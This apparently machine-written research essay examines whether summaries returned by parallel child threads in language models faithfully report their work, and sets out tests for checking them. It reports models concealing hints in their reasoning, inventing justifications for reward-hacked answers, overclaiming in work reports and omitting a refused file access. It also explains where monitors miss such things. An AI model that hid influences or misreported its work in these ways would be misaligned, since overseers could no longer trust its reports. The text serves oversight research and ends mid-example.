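# Whether the summaries that parallel reasoning threads return are faithful

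## Parent threads, child threads and what a faithful summary would be

In parallel reasoning, a language model divides its written reasoning among several threads and generates them at the same time. A *parent thread* assigns parts of the work to *child threads*. Each child works in its own context and then sends the parent a *return message*, which is usually short. In some of these systems, the rest of the child's work never enters the parent's context, and people who read the parent's reasoning don't see it either.

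This arrangement raises two questions. The first is whether return messages are faithful to the work behind them. The second is how training affects those messages when nobody grades them directly. Developers often reward such models only for a correct final result (an *outcome reward*).

### Chain of thought, spawn and join

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the tokens before it. *Chain of thought* is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why hard problems need it. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves up through a fixed stack of layers for each token. It can get from a late layer back to an early one only through a token the model has already written. A long enough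 series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory. Since models mostly write this text in ordinary language, a *monitor* (a person or a second model) can read it for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues stress that the text is incomplete, because the model may not write down all its relevant reasoning.

Long chains of reasoning run into two limits. The first is the *context window*, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, which a long search can fill before it finds anything. The second is delay. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*, estimate that a single thread generates 50 to 100 tokens a second for models such as GPT-4o, so reasoning through a complex problem could take from ten seconds to more than a minute. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in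 *ThreadWeaver*, point out that extra hardware does little to reduce this delay, because the model can't generate a token until it has generated the one before.

Splitting the work eases both limits. At 100 tokens a second, a chain of 6,000 tokens takes a minute. Three threads of 2,000 tokens, run in parallel, take twenty seconds plus some overhead, and no child has to fit the others' text in its context. The threads also need less computation in total, because the computation for a chain grows with the square of its length, according to Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*. Real gains can be smaller than in this example. The system that Lian and colleagues built ran at most 1.53 times as fast as a comparable sequential model, with roughly the same accuracy.

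The two operations that make this possible, *spawn* and *join*, come from how operating systems divide work among processors. In Pan and colleagues' version, the parent generates a spawn command containing a list of strings. The software that runs the model starts one child for each string, and the child receives nothing else from the parent. Each child runs on the same model as the parent and ends by generating a join command containing a string, which is the return message. Once every child has finished, the parent continues from its own earlier text plus the return messages. A child's *thread record* is everything it generated and every tool result it saw, whether or not the parent ever sees them.

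The more recent *Parason* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of work that a model can delegate to child threads: subtasks, which are parts of one solution, such as the separate cases of a proof, and trials, which are alternative attempts at the same thing. Only one trial needs to succeed, so some child threads will routinely return without a solution, and their summaries are the hard ones to trust.

### Reaching 27

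In the number game Countdown, a player combines a set of numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. Pan and colleagues use a version in which each number must appear exactly once. One of their examples has the target 27 and the numbers 22, 26, 31 and 53. Suppose a parent thread spawns two child threads. One starts with 53 − 22 = 31, which leaves 26, 31 and 31. The other starts with 22 + 26 = 48, which leaves 31, 48 and 53.

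The first child returns (53 − 22) / 31 + 26 = 27. Anyone can confirm, without looking at the record, that 53 − 22 is 31, 31 / 31 is 1, 1 + 26 is 27, and each number appears once. The equation is true whether the child found it at once or after forty failed attempts.

The second child returns "no solution", which a reader can't check from the summary alone. A thread could return this after trying every combination, after stopping at four, or after making an arithmetic error on the combination that would have worked. To tell these cases apart, a reader must read the thread record or repeat the search.

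Repeating the search is feasible here. Qin and colleagues count 1,152 search paths in a four-number game: six possible pairs times four operations for the first move, three pairs times four for the second, and one pair times four for the last. The opening move 22 + 26 is one of 24 possible first moves, so 48 paths remain. Checking them shows that "no solution" is correct for this branch. The closest any of them comes to the target is 48 + 31 − 53 = 26.

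Repeating such a search takes far more work as the game uses more numbers. For six numbers, *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) counts 6! orderings, 42 ways of placing the brackets and 4⁵ choices of operator, which gives 30,965,760 constructions, including duplicates. The same formula gives 7,680 for four numbers. Katz, Kokel and Sreedharan (2025), in *Seemingly Simple Planning Problems are Computationally Challenging*, classify the general game as NP-complete. It is in NP because a solution, where there is one, is a short list of operations that anyone can verify quickly. Nobody knows of a comparably short certificate that works in general for showing that no solution exists.

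How easily a parent can check a summary depends on the kind of claim it makes, and the child's success or failure is only a rough guide to that. A parent can check a solution directly, but it needs a search to check that there are no others. If the first child had added that its expression was the only solution, that claim would have been false, since 26 + 31 / (53 − 22) also makes 27. Such claims are usually harder to check outside arithmetic. A child that returns "no security flaw found in this code" has made the same kind of claim as "no solution", but the parent has no list of 48 paths to run again.

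That leaves the thread record, if the builders kept it. But the split was meant to keep this text out of the parent's context, so having the parent read all of it would undo much of the saving.

### Three relations that come apart

People use "faithful" for two relations and often mix in a third idea. *Report faithfulness* is agreement between the return message and the thread record, meaning that the message contains nothing false and omits nothing its reader needs. *Reasoning faithfulness* is agreement between the written record and the computation that produced the result. *Monitorability* is how well a given monitor can detect a given property of the model's behaviour from the material it has. At a join, that material may be the return message alone, and monitorability then depends on whether the message contains what this particular reader needs.

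Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that evidence for one such link does not establish another, and that researchers should state which links they tested and which they assumed. They also rank the material a monitor might see by its distance from the computation, starting with the closest: internal activations, raw reasoning, a processed or summarised version of that reasoning, and an explanation written for users. A thread's return message roughly fits the third category. They warn that summarising the reasoning can remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and can add false coherence or unsupported claims. Their experiments go no further than the raw reasoning, so they argue for this risk but do not measure it.

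Each of the three can fail while the other two hold. Only report faithfulness fails if the first Countdown child returns its correct expression but adds that it had tried every other opening first, when its record shows that it found the answer on the third attempt. The added claim is false, but the record is an honest trace of the computation and the parent has the expression it needs. A more damaging form is the *overclaim*, a report of work that the agent's own record shows it did not do. *MCAIR* (2026) defines the basic case with two scores of 0 or 1, one for whether the agent completed the task and one for whether its final report claims or strongly implies that it did. An episode that scores 0 for execution and 1 for the report counts as unfaithful. The reader loses out as well, because completion is usually what they wanted to know about.

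The best-known evidence on reasoning faithfulness comes from Anthropic. Its researchers slipped hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. They confirmed that the models were using the hints, then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. If such a model is given a correct hint in a child thread, it may write out a plausible derivation of A and return an accurate summary of that derivation. The parent then gets the right answer and a message that matches the record, but the record leaves out what led the model to choose A. Comparing the message with the record could not reveal this omission.

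Those models date from early 2025, and the questions were easy enough for them to answer without written reasoning. Anthropic acknowledged that harder tasks might make models write out more of their true reasoning. Still, the problem persists. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews the evidence and describes models trained to reason as more faithful than others but far from perfect. The problem also arises without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work finding that a frontier model may answer "Yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?".

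In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured reasoning faithfulness and monitorability in models trained to reason in fewer tokens. Since nobody can observe the computation directly, they scored faithfulness by how much a model's chain of thought helped other models predict its answers to related questions. The score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, while monitorability mostly held up. In a task of predicting diabetes from patient records, one retrained model kept naming glucose as the main risk factor after its answers had stopped reliably following glucose, and its faithfulness score dropped from 76.7% to 11.8%. Across the study, scores fell mainly because the models' answers had become less consistent, while the reasoning had lost rather little of its content.

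Monitorability can fail even when every word of the child's message is true. For example, a parent might ask for the year a company was founded. The child first tries to open a restricted file, is refused, and then finds the year on the company's public site. It returns only the year and the source. The child's record shows all of this, and its message gives the parent everything it asked for. But a security monitor that looks for attempts at unauthorised access and reads only the message could not detect the child's attempt to open the file.

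Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, put the point formally. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output and Y the property that the monitor is looking for, which they take to depend on the output and perhaps the prompt. Then

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y).

The left side measures how much the reasoning reveals about the output, given the prompt. The first term on the right is the part that bears on Y, and the second is everything else. An ideal monitor's gain in accuracy over reading the prompt alone is at most √(2 I(Y; Z | X)), so when the first term is zero the reasoning doesn't help even an ideal monitor, though the left side can still be large. They study a single chain of thought, but the same argument applies to a join. The founding-year message, for example, contains a lot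 of information about the answer but none about the restricted file.

A monitor can also misjudge reasoning when it has all the information it needs. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three language models a piece of code, another model's security analysis of it, that model's final answer and the reference answer. The jury unanimously accepted the analysis, which claimed that null characters inside a string would cause a buffer overflow. Human reviewers rejected it because the C functions in question all stop at the same null character. Anwar and colleagues would call this elicitation error, in which the monitor can see the output but fails to judge the property it is monitoring for. They distinguish this from an information gap, in which the monitor cannot interpret the reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores reasoning for legibility and coverage,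 roughly whether a reader can follow it and whether the needed steps are there. Both scores describe the text, so high scores do not guarantee that the monitor is competent to judge it.

### What a summary may leave out

A return message that left nothing out would repeat the thread record. Sparck Jones (1998), in *Automatic summarising*, defined a summary as a reduction of its source to what is important there, and dismissed the general-purpose summary as an illusion. What belongs in a summary depends on who will read it, in what situation and for what use. *What Makes a Good and Useful Summary?* (2020) sets out the uses in her scheme: a summary can help a reader decide whether to open the source, refresh the memory of someone who has already read it, or replace it. Return messages are mostly replacements, where omissions matter most because the parent will not open the source to fill a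 gap.

Two recent prompts for summarising an agent's work show how much a summary's content depends on its reader. In *DENSE* (2026), the summary is for an agent that will run the same task again. If approaches A, B and C failed and D worked, the summary should record only that D worked. The prompt in *GenMem* (2026) requires a numbered list of what the run did, signs of failure, and a note wherever the evidence is thin. It also forbids invented steps.

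If a Countdown child worked through 22 + 26 and 22 + 53 before it found the answer from 53 − 22, a summary in the first style would contain the winning expression and leave out the other two openings. That is a good summary for a parent that needs one solution, but a bad one for a parent that needs all the solutions, which would have to search both openings again. If approach A had been an attempt to guess a password, a security monitor would have needed information about A more than about D.

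Shortness alone is not evidence of unfaithfulness. Lewis-Lim and colleagues note that a complex diagnosis may take thousands of tokens to explain, but one sentence is enough to acknowledge that a user's suggestion influenced an answer. One of their training methods shortened a model's reasoning by 65%, and the model's faithfulness score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. A few extra words would make the second Countdown child's summary much more useful. "No solution; tried all 48 paths" is a definite claim that a reader can check against the record, and "no solution; stopped after 12" gives the parent a reason to keep the branch open.

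A child thread often has little information about its reader. In the design that Pan and colleagues describe, the child generates its message from its own work and the string it received at the spawn, without the rest of the parent's reasoning or the other children's results. If the string does not specify whether the parent needs one solution or all of them, the child has no other way to determine this. The message is also not written for a person who audits the run months later with another question in mind.

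## What each system keeps and discards at the join

Some systems give the child more information about its reader by passing it the parent's whole context. Others skip the summary and return everything the child wrote. It helps to know how a system moves text between its threads before judging a return message.

The systems can be compared mainly on four points: whether the child writes the message or software copies the child's text, what else the parent can read after the join, whether a log outside the model keeps the full thread record, and whether training adjusts the tokens that make up the message. If training does adjust them, reward can change how a child reports as well as how it works.

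The text a child thread receives when it starts also matters. THREAD, an earlier design in which threads can spawn further threads, uses one function for the text passed down to the child and another for the text returned to the parent.

### Messages that the child writes

In Adaptive Parallel Reasoning, the Countdown system that Pan and colleagues built, the parent's spawn(msgs) command gives each child one string, and the child's join(msg) command sends one string back.

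The join command does not restrict what msg contains. A child could return its whole search, or a count of the combinations it tried. In the Countdown experiments, though, a successful child returns only the solution path, and a child whose search failed returns no path at all. In the game with target 27, the parent would receive three arithmetic steps from the child that started with 53 − 22, and only an indication that no solution was found from the child that started with 22 + 26. By the end of training, parents were starting 8.2 children per problem on average, and the average sequence was 1,796 tokens long. A parent can therefore receive only a few lines of text from searches that total many thousands of tokens.

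The model learned this format by imitation. Pan and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 demonstrations written by a symbolic solver (an ordinary search program) before starting reinforcement learning. The solver's search function returns either "Goal reached" or "No result".

"No result" does not prove that no solution exists. At each position, the solver explores only the K moves that a simple scoring rule ranks highest. If K is smaller than the number of legal moves, the solver can miss a solution, and the published algorithm then returns the same "No result" as it would after an exhaustive search. The format therefore left out any account of failed work before a reward could have encouraged the omission.

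*The Era of Agentic Organization* (Chi, Dong and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft Research, describes a similar design called AsyncThink. One model plays both the parent, called the organizer, and the children, called workers. The parent writes a sub-query between two tags, and a free child starts work with only that sub-query and some general instructions. Meanwhile, the parent continues its own reasoning. When it needs the result, it writes a join tag, and the software adds the child's returned text to the parent's context.

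The instructions tell the child to return "Your short summary and valid expressions found". They request successes but not the child's other attempts or where it stopped. As in Pan and colleagues' system, demonstrations came before reinforcement learning, but here another language model, GPT-4o, wrote them. Chi and colleagues describe filtering out demonstrations with format errors, but they don't describe checking that the example summaries matched the example work.

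AsyncThink also allows a child's message to go unread, because the message reaches the parent only if the parent requests it. Chi and colleagues penalise several format errors, such as trying to join a sub-query that does not exist, but they do not list answering while a sub-query is still outstanding as one of them.

Moonshot AI uses the same pattern on a larger scale in its model Kimi K2.5. The model's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes a feature called Agent Swarm, in which the parent has one tool for defining a child and another for assigning it a task. The second tool's description includes the line "it will return a single message back to you". On BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web research questions, a child may make up to 100 tool calls before it sends that message.

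According to Kimi's launch announcement, a whole swarm can use at most 100 children and 1,500 tool calls. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), lists 300 children and 4,000 steps for the later K2.6.

Moonshot froze the children while it trained the parent, and treated the children's messages as observations from the environment. The tokens in those messages received no training signal at this stage. In Adaptive Parallel Reasoning and AsyncThink, by contrast, reinforcement learning adjusts both parent and child.

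In AsyncThink, the returned text appears twice, first as the child's output and then as part of the parent's context. Chi and colleagues train on the first copy but leave the second out of the training loss because the parent did not generate it. So when a paper reports masking returned text in the parent's sequence, the method may still train on that text in the child's sequence.

Sometimes a child ends before it can write its message. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) describes a multi-agent research system in which a task can end in four ways, only one of which the model chooses. AsyncThink limits its children to 512 tokens per sub-query in its mathematics experiments, and Moonshot sets step limits. Anyone mapping such a system needs to know what the parent receives when a child hits its limit, since a cut-off message could look like a finished one.

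### Folding a branch away

*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that starts child threads differently. It calls branch(description, prompt), where the description is a label of three to five words and the prompt contains the full instructions. The child receives the prompt along with the parent's context, which shows what the parent is working on and why. When the child ends by calling return(message), the software removes its intermediate steps from the context.

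Let aᵢ be the model's output at step i, and oᵢ the tool result that follows. An ordinary agent conditions each new output on its complete history, τ. A folding agent conditions on F(τ), where F cuts out the inside of every finished branch. Suppose that one branch runs from a₂ to a₄ and another from a₅ to a₈. After ten steps, the agent has

F(τ) = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₄, a₅, o₈, a₉, o₉, a₁₀, o₁₀).

Here a₂ is the call that opened the first branch. The next item, o₄, contains the return message, which the software inserts where the result of that call would normally go. Everything from o₂ to a₄ is gone, including the child's searches and their results. Later branches also inherit the folded history, so no later thread has the missing steps in its context.

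The branch's intermediate results are also removed. As a model processes text, the serving software stores these results for each token in a *key-value cache* to avoid computing them again. When a branch returns, the software rolls the cache back to the point where the branch began, so within the model, only the returned message carries information from the branch into the parent's later computation.

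Branches normally run one after another, and a branch cannot open further branches. Sun and colleagues also trained a version that could run several at once. It created about 2.3 parallel branches on average and read 110 web pages, compared with 80 for the standard version. It scored about the same on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents (61.3% against 62.0%).

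### Joins that pass on the full text

ThreadWeaver, the system from Lian and colleagues, keeps the full text of every child thread instead of summarizing it. The parent writes a numbered outline of independent subtasks, and the software starts a child for each item. Each child starts with the parent's context up to that point, including the outline. At the join, the software appends every child's text to the original context, and the parent continues from there. In one example, the parent is calculating the distance between two points. One child squares 6 to get 36, the other squares −9 to get 81, and the parent has both calculations in its context when it adds the results.

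The report is then automatically faithful, because the message and the record are the same text. One of Lian and colleagues' failure cases shows why this can matter. The task was to find the number of zeros at the end of 42!, and one child counted the factors of five and got 8 + 1 = 9. The other tried the same method on 10! and 25!, which was redundant. If the second child had written a summary, it might have returned "method confirmed". That would have been true, but a reader could have taken it for a second check of the answer. The full text shows that this child never worked on 42! itself.

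According to Pan and colleagues, PASTA, another 2025 system, also merges the complete context of each subtask back into the main thread. They object that this does little to reduce the context the parent has to hold. The same objection applies to ThreadWeaver. Its threads reduce waiting time, but after the join their text takes up the parent's context window much as a single long chain would.

### Files, message boards and workers that stay

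A child may also pass results to its parent outside the return message. In one published example from *Kimi K2.5*, a user asked for a web page about a complete playthrough of a video game, recorded in 32 files totalling 40 gigabytes. The parent started 32 children, one per video, and gave them file paths for saving their analyses. The first child returned a short message listing what it had created, an analysis file and 82 frames extracted from the video. The parent then opened the analysis files and built the page from them. In this run, the messages were closer to an index, and the parent got most of the content from the shared files.

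Files like these give the parent more to check, but some are better evidence than others. The child also wrote the analysis file, so it amounts to a longer report. The frames are copies of the source material, so a reader can check the analysis against them. Neither is a thread record, because they don't show which parts of the video the child skipped.

Context-Folding has a similar side channel in programming tasks, where a branch can edit files in a shared code repository. Folding removes the reasoning behind an edit from the context but leaves the edit in the repository, so the parent can check a branch's summary of a change by opening the file.

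In *ArcticSwarm*, a child that finishes a task returns to a pool, keeps its record, and becomes a reviewer the next time it is idle. Moonshot's parent can also reuse a named child, but the tool for assigning tasks launches a new agent each time. The new agent appears to get the child's name and instructions, but no memory of the earlier work.

Threads may also exchange messages. ArcticSwarm includes tools for posting to a shared board and reading it, and Pan and colleagues list any-to-any messaging and subscriptions as possible extensions of their system. A child's result may then depend on information that was in neither its original instructions nor the parent's transcript. The child's record has to include the messages it received so that a later reader can tell where a claim came from.

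### The systems compared

The table covers the systems for which the sources describe the join itself. "Training" refers to the reinforcement learning that each source describes.

| System | What the child starts with | What the parent receives | Where the full record goes | Does training adjust the message? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Parallel Reasoning, from Pan and colleagues | One string from the parent | Text the child writes; in Countdown, a solution path or no path | Stays out of the parent's context; no rule for logs | Yes |
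| AsyncThink, from Chi and colleagues | A sub-query and general instructions | A short summary the child writes, if the parent asks for it | Stays out of the parent's context; no rule for logs | Yes, in the child's own sequence |
| Context-Folding, from Sun and colleagues | The parent's context and a prompt | A message the child writes, plus any changes to shared files | Leaves the context at the join; training keeps it as a separate sequence | Yes |
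| Agent Swarm, from *Kimi K2.5* | A system prompt and a task | A single message the child writes, plus any shared files | Stays out of the parent's context; a gateway logs some training runs | No |
| ThreadWeaver, from Lian and colleagues | The parent's context, including the outline | The child's full text | Stays in the parent's context | Yes, as part of the child's text |
| PASTA, as described by Pan and colleagues | Not stated | The complete context of each subtask | Stays in the main thread's context | Not stated |

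The second and third columns vary independently. Context-Folding and ThreadWeaver both let the child see the parent's context, but Context-Folding returns a summary and ThreadWeaver returns everything.

### How much the parent loses

Sun and colleagues describe their agent's search for a research publication that met several conditions. The agent found a candidate, failed to confirm that it met all of them, widened its search and found the right one. The full history came to 107,000 tokens. Four branches reduced this to 6,000 tokens in the parent's context, a cut of about 94%.

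The 6,000 tokens also include the parent's own reasoning and its calls to the branches, so the messages averaged less than 1,500 tokens each. The discarded text averaged about 25,000 tokens per branch, so the messages replaced text at least 16 times their own length.

Much of the missing text was probably document extracts rather than reasoning. In this setup, a search shows the first 512 tokens of each of ten documents by default, so one search can add 5,120 tokens to the context. About 21 such searches would account for all 107,000. A parent rarely needs all those extracts again, and dropping them may not affect its work. But a reader would consult them to check whether a document supports the child's claim about it.

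This example is fairly typical of the trained agent. On BrowseComp-Plus, its main thread averaged 7,752 tokens, while the agent processed more than 100,000 in total. The degree of compression depends on training as well as design. Before reinforcement learning, the same model with the same branching tools averaged 12,195 tokens in its main thread.

### Removal from the context and deletion from the log

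All these figures describe what the parent can read, not what the operator stores. In Sun and colleagues' notation, folding replaces τ with F(τ) as the input to the next step, but the software can still keep τ on disk. Removing text from the context hides it from the parent, but an outside reader loses it only if the operator deletes it, never saves it or refuses access to it. The consequences for monitoring depend heavily on whether the text is hidden only from the parent or also unavailable to outside readers.

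Training often requires keeping the text for a while. Sun and colleagues store each branch as a separate sequence when they train their agent. Pan and colleagues and Chi and colleagues also train on the children's tokens, so their software must hold those tokens at least until it updates the model. Moonshot's children are frozen, so training does not require keeping their tokens. However, *Kimi K2.5* describes a gateway in its training software that keeps detailed records of requests and responses for environments that work only through a standard model interface.

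Even if records are kept for training, an operator may not keep them after deployment. The papers on Adaptive Parallel Reasoning, AsyncThink and Context-Folding do not specify what an operator should store at that stage. Two companies could run the same model with the same join, and an auditor might find every child's record at one company but only the parents' transcripts at the other.

The efficiency gains come from keeping text out of the context window and the key-value cache, which takes up scarce memory on the processors, so they do not depend on deleting the text. It could go in ordinary storage, which is far cheaper. At about four characters per token, the 107,000-token history would take up less than half a megabyte as plain text.

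A log is useful for checking return messages only if it contains the child threads' own text, the tool results they saw, and a link from each message to the thread that produced it. Saving every complete request and response would capture most of this, because each request contains the context the model had at that point. If the operator saves only the parent's requests, the log will contain the return messages but none of the work behind them.

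## How to test a return message against its thread

A tester who has a return message and the record of its thread can check the message's claims one by one. Other questions require new runs in which the tester controls the child thread's input, or a comparison between monitors given different amounts of text. The four tests below examine different steps between the child's computation and its eventual reader, so a system can pass one and fail another.

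### Test 1: Check each claim against the record

The tester splits the message into claims that could be true or false separately, then checks each one against the record. A claim is *supported* if the record fully establishes it, *contradicted* if the record shows otherwise, and *unsupported* if the record does neither. Suppose the second Countdown child returns "no solution; tried all 48 paths", but its record stops after 12. The record contradicts the claim about the 48 paths. The claim that there is no solution is true, but trying 12 paths can't establish it, so it is unsupported.

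*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes claims that lack support from claims that are false. The study also needed an *unresolved* category for claims that couldn't be settled from the available records, which included 56 of the 395 claims in one of its collections. Counting such claims as supported would make the messages look better than they are.

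The tester should settle the scoring rule in advance, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) recommends. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported that installing some software packages had created a particular file. According to the record, the file was absent beforehand and the installation succeeded, but the agent never looked for the file afterwards. The human annotators accepted the claim because such installations normally create the file, while an automated checker rejected it. Either rule is defensible, but scores are comparable only if the tester applies the same one throughout.

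Sweeping claims need more evidence than narrow ones. One untried path contradicts "tried all 48 paths", but supporting the claim takes evidence of all 48. Likewise, the record supports "did not open any restricted file" only if it would have captured every attempt. Zhao and colleagues point out that no field in a log can show an event that was never logged. For actions outside the model, the tester therefore needs a second record that the agent doesn't write, such as the file server's log.

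The tester then lists what the message leaves out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) matched the claims in coding agents' reports to the actions in their logs and counted the actions that no claim mentioned. But this count gives reading a file the same weight as deleting one. The omissions that matter are the *material* ones, which could change what the reader does next.

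Zhao and colleagues don't address who decides what is material. The prompt that produced the summary can't settle this, because it was written with one reader in mind. The prompt in *DENSE*, for example, excludes failed approaches but requires unresolved issues and anything left behind in the environment, which suits an agent that will repeat the task. It is better for each reader to list what the message must include before seeing it. The parent's list might include how much of the search the child finished, and a security monitor's might include any refused access. The founding-year message left out the attempt to open a restricted file, so it would pass on the parent's list but fail on the monitor's.

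This test doesn't measure whether the child's reasoning is faithful. An accurate summary gets a perfect score even if the record it summarizes gives a false account of how the child reached its result. Anthropic researchers observed such reasoning in models they trained in settings that rewarded wrong answers when a hint pointed to them. The models learned to choose the hinted answers more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. It often contained made-up arguments for the wrong answer.

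### Test 2: Plant a hint and follow it

To look for undisclosed influences, the tester runs a child on a task, then runs it again with a hint that points to a different result. If the child switches to the hinted result, the tester checks whether the record mentions the hint's influence, and then whether the message does. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) follows the first part of this procedure for single chains of thought. It picks the hinted option at random from those the model did not originally choose, and scores only the cases where the model switches to it.

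Anthropic's 2025 experiments, described earlier, used a method from Turpin and colleagues (2023). Chains that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the low disclosure rates. When the hint came with a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 41% of the time and DeepSeek R1 19%. Disclosure can also vary greatly with the kind of hint. In a study of DeepSeek R1 on 445 logic puzzles, cited in *Lie to Me* (2026), the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones, so a tester who plants only misleading hints could badly overestimate disclosure.

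These experiments stop at the chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) also compares the reasoning of 12 open-weight models with the answers they gave to users. It covers 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that a hint had suggested. About 88% of the reasoning texts contained words related to the hint, but only 33% of the answers did. Such words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B used them in 93% of its reasoning texts but in none of its 819 answers.

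These rates come from answers to users, so they may not carry over to return messages to a parent, but they do show how much disclosure can disappear when a model writes up its reasoning. The measure is also crude, because it counts any text that contains a keyword such as "source" or "pattern", even if the word has nothing to do with the hint, and it misses paraphrases.

A further difficulty is that the child might have reached the hinted result anyway. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, work out how much this uncertainty matters. Let p₁ be the rate of the hinted result with the hint and p₀ the rate without it, and let R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁. If a monitor flags a share s of the hinted results, then the share it catches of those the hint actually caused lies between

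max(0, (s + R − 1)/R) and min(1, s/R).

In an invented example, 50 of 100 runs give the hinted result with the hint and 10 of 100 give it without. Then R is 0.8, so the hint caused at least 40 of the 50 results. If it caused exactly 40 and a monitor flags 30 of the 50, the monitor caught 75% of the 40 if all its flags fall on them, but only 50% if 10 flags fall on the other results.

Earlier evaluations used the upper bound. Fu and colleagues found that the choice of bound can reverse a conclusion. After training, one model's score on one task rose by 12.45 points with the upper bound but fell by 6.22 with the lower. The bounds are equal when p₀ is zero, so the simplest remedy is to hint at a result the child never produces on its own.

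Newer work suggests that obvious hints make monitoring look easier than it is. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) gave seven models the same irrelevant detail in two ways. In the explicit version, they told the model to act on the detail and hide that it had done so. In the implicit version, they mentioned the detail in passing, for example by remarking that an airline had been criticised for its labour practices. In everyday choices between two options, a monitor reading the reasoning detected 62% of the changed decisions in the explicit version and 16% in the implicit one. In a coding task, where models chose which software library to use, the figures were 94% and 93%.

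Adding an instruction to focus on practical factors cut detection of the implicit influence from 16% to 5%, but the detail still changed almost as many decisions. Detection improved when models had to work through several linked facts to connect the detail to an option, rising from 12% to 51% on a matched set of details.

The string a parent passes to a child can contain casual remarks of this kind, along with instructions to stick to the essentials. A hint test for child threads should therefore include both casual details and overt instructions. It should also use the deployed system's spawn instructions, since those could affect what the child writes down.

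Even a careful hint test measures only whether a child thread discloses one planted influence. A child that mentions the hint may still misdescribe the rest of its reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can also be faithful without mentioning the hint.

### Test 3: Change the message, then change the findings

To test whether the parent's later reasoning depends on the child's message, the tester stops a run at the join, edits the message, leaves the rest of the parent's context unchanged, and lets the parent continue. The edit might reverse the finding, remove a caveat or delete the message altogether. In Countdown, the tester could replace "no solution" with "no solution; stopped after 12" and see whether the parent reopens the branch.

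If the parent's answer changes, it depended on the message. If it doesn't, the parent may have had enough information without it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the same problem in a single chain of thought. Information should flow from the prompt through the reasoning to the answer, but it can also go straight from the prompt to the answer. The reasoning may then look sufficient to explain the answer even though the model didn't need it. At a join, the parent can similarly bypass the message by answering from its existing context.

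Next, the tester changes what the child finds. For example, if a web page in the founding-year task gives 1987, the tester changes the year to 1991 and lets the child continue from there. If the message still gives 1987, the child's answer came from somewhere else, perhaps from what the model learned in training. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that coding agents' reports drift towards the stated plan when the work departs from it, so findings that conflict with the child's expectations are especially worth testing.

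Edits to a thread's record should leave it coherent. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) does this in a simulated customer-support desk by changing one of an agent's actions and replaying the run, so the simulation generates every later result. For example, if the changed action looks up a product that doesn't exist, the lookup fails as it would in a real run.

Both halves of the test need controls, because a model may give different answers to the same input. Lewis-Lim and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question to measure this variation. A tester can also rerun the unedited case several times and compare how often the answer changes with and without the edit. Paraphrases are another control, since rewording a message without altering its meaning should rarely change the parent's answer.

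The test can't show that a message is true, because a parent can depend strongly on a false one. A message that correctly reflects one altered finding may still misreport the others.

### Test 4: Give two monitors different views

To measure how much worse a monitor does with only the message, the tester gives one copy of the monitor the message and another the full record. Both copies should run on the same model and look for the same behaviour, in threads where the tester already knows the right answer. The difference in detection shows how much information the message left out that this monitor could have used.

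Mohammadi ran a close equivalent of this test on 400 support-desk runs, of which 100 were clean and 300 each contained one deliberate fault. Four of the six fault types left the final reply unchanged. For example, an agent might issue a refund without checking eligibility and still send the customer the usual confirmation. A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the clean versions of the same runs just as often. It could not have told the two versions apart, because its input was identical in both cases.

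The same model, shown every step and told to check each one, flagged all 200 of those faults and none of the 100 clean runs. But of four promises invented in the reply itself, it flagged one every time and the other three only once in 42 cases. A monitor with the full record may therefore need explicit instructions to check the message against that record.

The judge's instructions also affected the comparison between views. Mohammadi measured detection as the flag rate on faulty runs minus the flag rate on the matching clean runs. For faults that left the reply unchanged, a judge that saw every step scored 1.00 when told to check the steps, but 0.69 when asked only about the reply. A tester who changes both what the judge sees and its instructions can't attribute the difference in scores to the missing text.

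### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 100 child threads each had access to a shortcut, such as a leaked answer, and we know from controlled runs that 40 used it. Of those 40, 36 disclose the shortcut in their records and 10 disclose it in their messages. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the 10 are among the 36.

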